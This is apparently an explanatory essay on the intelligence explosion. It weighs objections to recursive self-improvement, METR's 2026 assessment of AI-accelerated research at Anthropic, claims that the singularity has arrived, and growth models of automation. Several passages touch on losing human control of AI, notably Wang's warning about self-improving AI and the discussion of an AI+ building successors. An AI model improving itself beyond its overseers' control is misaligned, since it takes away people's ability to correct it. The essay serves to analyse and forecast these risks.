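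One reason improvement might not keep accelerating is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Replacing the angler doesn't make them easier to catch. AI researchers would also face the shortage of easy discoveries that human researchers face.

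This is surely right, but it shows only that β is greater than zero. An explosion can still happen if λ is greater than β. Similarly, fish get harder to catch as a pond empties, but the total catch can still rise if selling each fish pays for more anglers.

Thorstad's own example, the eighteen-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, illustrates the gap in the argument. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, roughly a three-million-fold increase. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty. That did not happen because better chips do not produce more human researchers. The number of AI researchers could grow as chips improve, at least in part, although making better chips also takes factories and equipment that AI researchers could not multiply so easily.

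Other fields have steeper diminishing returns, and the estimates for AI software lie on both sides of the threshold. The objection could therefore be correct, but only if β is at least as large as λ, and the general observation that ideas get harder to find does not show whether it is.

The other objection is that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cited a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each area, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. He added that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

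This evidence is hard to interpret because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go researchers measure skill in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Ord's account of the rating system implies that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A player who gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and both descriptions are equally correct.

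An intelligence explosion requires better AI to speed up AI research. Neither Elo ratings nor odds measure that effect, so choosing the scale on which progress looks faster does not show that an explosion would happen. Thorstad's evidence does make it doubtful that adding computing power would be enough to cause one. That evidence is less of a problem for models in which A is efficiency, because they use the number of AI researchers and do not require a measure of each one's intelligence.

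Some of the disagreement is about which claim people are defending. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also reply to the recent critics, using philosophical and empirical arguments. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

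This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the original idea distinctive. Thorstad could accept a burst of rapid progress and still be right that nothing supports growth over many orders of magnitude. Even so, a hundredfold increase in research capacity, though far short of the strong version, would be one of the largest changes in the history of science.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

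Other critics reject the idea that intelligence can explode. Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to rank every mind on a single scale with humans partway up. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Machines already surpass humans at some kinds of thinking and lag behind at others, and Kelly expected future machines to have various mixes of strengths and weaknesses.

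In an essay the same year, the AI researcher François Chollet made the related argument that intelligence develops for a particular body and environment. He asked whether a human brain would learn to control an octopus's body on the sea floor. He also argued that much of human ability comes from culture, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would not produce a much more capable being. In later work, as Ord explains, Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. By that definition, a system does not become more intelligent if it masters many more tasks only because developers gave it more data and computing power.

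Chalmers had already restated the argument without relying on a single scale of intelligence. His version needs only one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming might be such an ability. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improve along with it, they will grow explosively too. The initial system does not need to match humans overall, provided it is good enough at improving itself.

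This answers Kelly's claim that an intelligence explosion requires minds to be ranked on a single scale. Someone can reject the idea of general intelligence and still ask whether AI systems that are better at AI research will produce successors that are even better at it. Chollet's point about environments has a similar answer for software, because AI systems inside a company would already have access to its tools, data and research papers.

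But the restated argument also has a weaker conclusion. It covers only the self-amplifying ability, so each other ability that people care about needs its own evidence that it would rise too. Chalmers thought the connection was more plausible for science than for happiness. Programs are unusually easy to check, since a developer can run them and see whether they work. Ord noted that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at work whose quality is hard to judge. An explosion could therefore be confined to fields such as mathematics and software.

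Even if a measure of a system's ability went to infinity, the system might not have unlimited intelligence. Suppose an engineer measures a system by the average number of tasks it attempts per mistake. The figure is 100 at 99% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at perfect accuracy, but another system might still be able to do much harder tasks. Ord warned that this applies to a popular measure from the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. An infinite score would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks of that type.

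The choice of scale matters less for deciding whether a model leads to a finite-time singularity. A quantity and its logarithm can grow in very different ways, as with chess odds and Elo ratings, but if either becomes infinite at some date, the other must too. So people who disagree about whether progress is exponential or linear might still agree about whether a model leads to a singularity.

### Limits on the size of an explosion

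The remaining objections are that an explosion could begin but would be limited in speed or extent. The most important of these is probably the problem of bottlenecks. In Thorstad's example, people can speed up the parts of an algorithm that take nine-tenths of its running time but not the rest, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Making the improvable parts a thousand times as fast makes the whole about 9.9 times as fast, and making them a million times as fast adds almost nothing more.

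Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks of this kind in AI research: human judgement, computing power for experiments, computing power to run the AI researchers, computing power for training, and data. If a company has a million AI researchers but only enough chips to test a few hundred ideas a day, most of the researchers will be waiting for results. In the growth equation, λ falls as the workforce grows, so r can start above 1 and later drop below it.

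The first of two replies is that researchers tend to work around a scarce input. With few chips, they can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully, and better researchers should be better at choosing. This could raise the limit considerably but is unlikely to remove it, because some ideas fail only at full scale.

The second reply is that a limited speed-up can still be dramatic. Ord considered the case in which AI makes research ten times as fast but the curve of progress otherwise keeps its shape, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Progress would not become infinite or sustain its own acceleration, but many of the dangers people associate with an explosion would remain, because society would have a tenth of the time to respond. A bottleneck that permits a tenfold speed-up is therefore strong evidence against superintelligence within days,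 but hardly any evidence against a very disruptive decade.

Physical limits also restrict the size of an explosion more than they prevent one. Thorstad noted that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed chips are hard to keep from overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are strong reasons to doubt endless improvement in the current kind of chip. They are weaker reasons to doubt a software explosion, which assumes a fixed stock of chips. But no algorithm can keep getting more efficient for ever, and computer scientists may already be close to the best possible methods for some tasks.

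It is hard to say how far away the final limits are. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to expect some room above the human level, but it does not show how much, or whether AI researchers could get there from current methods. Ord listed several lower limits that might stop an intelligence explosion first. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack information that people have never written down. A process that stalled at one of these limits might resume years later, when researchers found a different approach.

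### Choosing not to build a successor

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation. People might decide that it was too dangerous and use laws, funding decisions or even military force to stop it. He doubted that they could prevent it indefinitely.

Machines might also decline to build better machines. An AI+ could recognise that a more capable successor might not share its goals and conclude that building one would be a mistake, as some people have concluded about AI+ itself. Or its designers might have made it reluctant to build successors. Good's argument shows at most that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the explosion happens only if it does.

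A supporter could answer that only one system needs to want to build better ones. Chalmers accepted this if that system came first, since nothing else could stop it. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to keep it from going further and have a reason to do so.

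## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. It is less clear whether the same is true of other companies. It is also unclear whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

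### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers studied test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

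METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing models over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. But different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch can estimate how hard each test is and place all the models on one scale. The size of a point is arbitrary, but for reference, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

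The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of making the comparison gave different results, some of which appear in Lorica's summary and others in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
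|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across methods of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times (perhaps 1.3–3) |

At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the result depends partly on the method. The 1.4 figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic has found better ways to use AI in research, or that it sped up for other reasons, such as catching up with rivals. The comparison may also omit other companies' best internal models, which would make the industry look slower than it is.

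METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier one because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read that way. The difference matters because a jump might have a one-off cause, whereas a steeper slope means that whatever sped up progress is still having an effect.

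### Is AI the cause?

METR concluded that AI was the cause partly because it was confident that the obvious alternative, a faster increase in the computing power Anthropic used for training, had not happened. Employees also said that they used AI heavily, mostly as an assistant and only rarely to do research on its own. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

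If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Nobody can observe that scenario, so the 80% is a judgement.

Ruling out training compute leaves several other explanations. Anthropic might have hired researchers faster, run more experiments, bought better data or had a lucky run of ideas. Growth in staff or spending would explain a faster pace only if that growth sped up, because steady growth was already part of the earlier trend. METR had staffing data to check this, but outsiders can't follow the check in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

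Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic in the coming weeks. His reason for secrecy is serious. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to benefit if investors believed its product improves itself, so the claim that AI is speeding up its research needs more outside checking than it has had.

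The choice of baseline also matters. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview had the same problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that report, gives the recent slope as anywhere from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the trend line. More frequent releases can also make a company seem to be progressing faster, so in its own tests for acceleration, Epoch AI tried drawing straight lines between record-setting models.

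Perhaps the index's most important weakness is that it favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. A rough calculation suggests this could have a large effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. In their model, a capability score depends on the product of the two, which would have grown about 13.5-fold a year. For the score to rise 1.9 times as fast, the product would have to grow about 140-fold a year. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about thirtyfold a year instead of threefold.

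Anthropic's figures may differ from these industry estimates, but a tenfold change in the annual gain would be very surprising while people still led the research. Either AI assistance is extremely effective, or scores on this kind of test have been rising faster than general ability. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because developers can train models directly on problems with checkable answers. METR limited its conclusion to "well specified tasks".

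### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a formal threshold for acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

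Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. That reading is reasonable but not certain. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the required doubling, and the interval extends well to either side. The policy also requires comparing progress with the fastest earlier period, whereas METR suspected that its own baseline was slow. On the other hand, the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has seen.

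In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 2026 had also crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's researchers thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

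In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them individually about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 supports this caution. Either people greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or their own labour was never the main limit on progress.

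People have overestimated how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful current systems are, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

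Counting output avoids this problem, but writing code is only part of a researcher's work. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents became common. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive. In a simple model of this reasoning, research output depends on both code and other work, such as deciding what to test. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one half, research output is about 2.8 times as high.

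This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI agents can write verbose code, and when code becomes easier to produce, people use it for less important things. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Two further measures are closer to research itself. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The Claude model Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it measures computing use rather than results. The share could also still be small if it started near zero.

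### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cotra warned that if acceleration compounds, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration will compound. AI could work like a large round of hiring, which gives progress a boost that fades as ideas get harder to find. The acceleration can sustain itself only if r in the growth equation is above 1.

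Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to this condition. Their calculation, published in September 2026, follows the loop round once.

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been growing about threefold a year. They inferred that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. Across past models, a 1% increase in computing power went with a rise of about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. They assumed that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect.
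3. To keep the loop going, this 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by at least another 1%. That works out at about 15% per point.

Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point if spread evenly. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The true figure is probably below 9%, since the fourfold gain is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues considered too high. People's work is also only one input to research, so making people four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold.

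The recent figure may be higher, however, because an average over 16 points hides any rise within the period, and AI surely helped researchers more at the end than at the beginning. If the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the return on the later points would be about 13%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that self-sustaining acceleration was not yet happening but might be near.

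The threshold is as uncertain as the comparison with it, because it depends on the ratio between two growth rates, and estimates of both vary widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. The table shows how the threshold changes with this estimate, and with a hypothetical tenfold growth in research effort.

| Yearly growth in efficiency of algorithms | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
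|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

With Ho's figure, a return of 9% would already be enough, but with the faster growth in effort it would be far too low. The faster growth is plausible because companies have recently devoted much more computing power to AI agents, and the calculation leaves this out for lack of data. Comparing 15% with 9% is therefore useful mainly for showing what researchers would need to measure.

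METR's later finding makes the feedback loop look stronger than the September calculation did, but it doesn't establish whether the return is above the threshold. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, while the threshold concerns how much each further gain adds. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff throughout, so the loop was not the only source of its progress. The pace could have doubled even with a return below the threshold if AI gave research a large but temporary boost.

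The Slack polls suggest a higher return. At a gain of 15% per point, research productivity doubles in five points, so a real doubling between Mythos 5 and the newest model would pass the test if the newest model is less than five points above Mythos 5. But this evidence is too weak to support such an important conclusion. A better test would be to give similar research teams successive models and the same computing power, then measure how much more progress they make with each model.

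### Reasons to expect a spurt

The acceleration could fade even if METR's finding is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include two METR researchers, describe several ways this could happen.

One possibility, discussed in the previous section, is that AI development speeds up only in work that is easy to check. The feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities useful for optimising AI systems, not the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The acceleration METR found is in the area where this account predicts it. However, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, and broad progress could then follow quickly.

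AI might also help with only some parts of developing a model. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Agents could make many such gains within a few months, but progress would slow again once the easy ones ran out. The basic design of a model has much more room for improvement, but testing a new design takes a lot of computing power, so agents learn more slowly whether their ideas work.

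A shortage of computing power would limit the gains from better algorithms as well as the number of experiments. Many improvements in algorithms have shown their full value only when companies trained larger models, and companies cannot be sure of getting the chips to do that. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

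METR responds to this kind of argument by saying that it looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found none that seemed likely to stop further acceleration within twelve months. Its conclusion carries some weight because few outsiders have seen so much of a company's data. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it.

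### Claims that the singularity has arrived

On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), which quotes the post, notes that he named no model and offered no evidence in it. Musk was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved it.

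Computers have verified the proof. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that organisations in the Lean community announced the day after its release that they had "full confidence" in it. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, so it is unlikely that a bug in one of them let an error through.

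Because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong statement, the Lean community confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in its shared library, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproven assumptions. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one important family of functions, but not the broadest versions.

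Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. No human could read all of it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and Alpöge admitted that he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The listing does not indicate doubt about the proof.

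The proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone. Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematics is also the clearest example of work that a computer can check, so success there is as consistent with a narrow acceleration as with Musk's claim.

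Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. In a post reprinted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can match what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users replied that a 17-year-old already has 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis carry paying customers.

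The first reply is partly fair, but it doesn't explain why billions of hours of data have not been enough. The harder question is whether driving counts, since driving and robotics could be classed as physical skills rather than cognitive ones. Nick Bostrom, who takes the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, offers a better counterexample. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he observed in the summer of 2026 that AI could not keep learning from experience as people do, and compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Learning on the job is clearly a cognitive ability, and most skilled work depends on it.

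Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, made a more careful statement on the same day as Musk. According to Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026), he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that could improve itself without constraint, or of one a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. This warning about systems he thinks may be coming is compatible with everything METR found, whereas Musk's claim is not.

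Musk had said before that the singularity had been reached, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said so in the summer. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that these executives had not defined the word, and argued that AI met none of several common definitions.

The answer varies more across Chalmers's three senses. In the loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, a supporter of Musk has a reasonable case, because progress at a leading company has sped up and few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. But this sense is so weak that someone could have made the same claim during the industrial revolution.

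A singularity in the very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite, has not happened. Under Ord's theorem, it would require the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or one every month or two. This does not show that any single model took less time to develop, because a company can work on several at once.

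The moderate sense, an intelligence explosion, matters most for Musk's claim. For it to happen, machines that surpass every human must design better machines, which must then do the same. METR found that people were using AI as an assistant and saw signs that it would soon do more research by itself. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. A system far more intelligent than humans could do so, since building AI is one of the things its makers do best.

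## How fast could the economy and science change?

Even if AI is speeding up its own development, the world economy still grows by only about 3% a year. For the rest of the world to change as quickly, AI would have to speed up other sciences too, and people or machines would have to turn the results into medicines, power plants and factories. Any of these steps could be slow, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that all of them will probably be fast.

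### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI matches human researchers. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened at that pace, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, with people thinking and negotiating no faster than they did.

Their argument starts from research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into science and technology. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's potential contribution grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year a model of given ability needs about a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have about 2.5 times as many chips. This hardly affects the total while AI does little of the research. They expect AI to contribute as much as all human researchers within two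 decades, a point they call parity. Total effort then grows at nearly AI's rate.

They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% for AI and 4% for humans. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time: AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

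They don't assume that the current rate lasts. For the decade after parity, they give two scenarios.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

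To turn effort into progress, they apply Jones's equation for research, used earlier for AI software, to the whole economy:

(1/A) dA/dt = αS^λ A^−β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. Following Bloom and his co-authors, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so ideas get harder to find very quickly. With 4% more researchers each year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century.

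Making a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end. Progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times the effort, because the pace of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, and 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort must also grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research, which is another factor of 29 over ten years. The conservative scenario provides far more effort than this, enough for over 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

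The margin is so large that the exact growth rates matter little. Even if AI effort only doubled every year, it would still be roughly enough. The conclusion depends much more on whether AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, and whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories, equipment and time.

### Work that cannot be hurried

The bottleneck that Thorstad described for algorithms also limits whole projects. If AI cuts a project's duration by a share s, the project becomes 1/(1−s) times as fast, so cutting nine years from a ten-year project makes it ten times as fast.

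Many real projects have a larger fixed part. In a five-year cancer trial, doctors might have to follow patients for two years to see whether they live longer. If AI designed the trial, found the patients and analysed the results instantly, the trial would still take two years, making it only 2.5 times as fast. A power plant that takes eight years from proposal to operation, including two years of construction, would be finished four times as fast if design and permits were instant.

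Institutions add delays of their own. In 2020, advisers to the US drug regulator met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results. The regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

However, long trials do not necessarily limit the number of new drugs. If companies ran ten times as many two-year trials at once, ten times as many results would arrive each year after the initial wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed lags would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. But ten times as many trials also need roughly ten times as many patients, and if each trial depends on the result of the last, only five rounds fit in a decade.

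MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by modelling research effort as C^0.7 P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P stays fixed while C rises 10 million-fold, research effort rises nearly 80,000-fold. With this formula, enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of equipment.

That is the point in dispute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula. Suppose it is 0.5 and thinking starts with the same 70% weight. If C and P both start at 1, research effort becomes

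S = 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P)

However much C grows, S never exceeds about 3.3 times its starting level (1/0.3). With λ at 0.75, the initial speed-up is therefore at most about 2.5-fold. So a moderate change in one assumption reduces the progress made in a decade from a century's worth to at most 25 years' worth.

Their best reply is that the amount of equipment would not stay fixed. If experiments were scarce, companies would build more laboratories, and AI could direct the people, and later the robots, working in them. With almost unlimited thinking available, researchers could also choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that average progress can be rapid even if particle physics and medicine stand still, because mathematics and computer science need few experiments. This is less convincing, since most people would not consider a century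 of mathematics without any new medicine to be a century of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a model suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which AI researchers first do all the work that can be done in parallel, leaving experiments that must be done one after another. Technological growth then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort increases 10 million-fold over a decade at a steady percentage rate, growth rises from 1.5% a year to 19.6% only by the end of the decade. The decade as a whole brings about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear in this model, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

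### Factories that build factories

Faster science alone would not produce more steel or electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once AI and robots can do almost all skilled work. Today, a factory that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. Robots that can mine, build and assemble would remove this limit, so factories could produce more factories.

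In one example, a robot costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock, replacing five workers who each earn $50,000. After $25,000 for power, computing and wear, it earns about $225,000 a year and pays for itself in less than six months. If the owners reinvested the money, the number of robots could double in that time. But millions of robots would drive down the price of the work they do, so later ones would take longer to pay for themselves.

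Construction times suggest slower growth. Power plants and advanced factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and owners use three-quarters of factory capacity for copying, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows only that no law of nature forbids such speeds, since fruit flies do not have to build the industries that supply their food.

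Natural resources would probably not stop growth early. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times what people use now. With current designs, this would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the estimated total in known and undiscovered deposits. Those deposits hold enough copper for roughly five doublings of energy use before people need poorer ores or other materials.

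### When automation makes growth explode

Simple arithmetic shows why replacing workers is not enough to make growth explode. If machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, where K is the amount of capital and A is the output that each unit of it produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, growth is

growth rate = sA − δ

The world invests about a quarter of its output and has roughly three dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output. If 5% of that capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3%, which is close to the present rate.

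Better machines would now raise the growth rate itself. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in about two and a half years. If the rates of investment and wear stayed the same, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year instead of 33 cents. MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot produces more than that, at least until competition reduces its earnings.

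In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which machines produce all goods. If technology improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in their model speeds up without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If machines also improve technology, output can become infinite at a finite date. This can happen in their model even while people still do part of the work, provided the feedback from output to research is strong enough.

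A rough calculation suggests that it would have to be very strong. Suppose capital accounts for a third of production and grows in line with output. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output and capital by 1.5% in the long run. If 1% more capital speeds up research by b%, the exponent in the growth equation is

r = 1 − β + 1.5b

With β at 2.4, r exceeds 1 only if b is above 1.6, more than double MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75 for the effect of all research effort. But if machines do all the work in both production and research, the model still reaches infinity at this β, because the stock of machines grows ever faster and outpaces the difficulty of finding ideas.

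In their 2025 review, Trammell and Korinek describe the two processes as capital that can "self-replicate" and "self-improve". They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both, speeding up growth. Cunningham and colleagues object that such reviews largely set aside the possibility that the acceleration will be only narrow, as described in the previous section.

### Weak links

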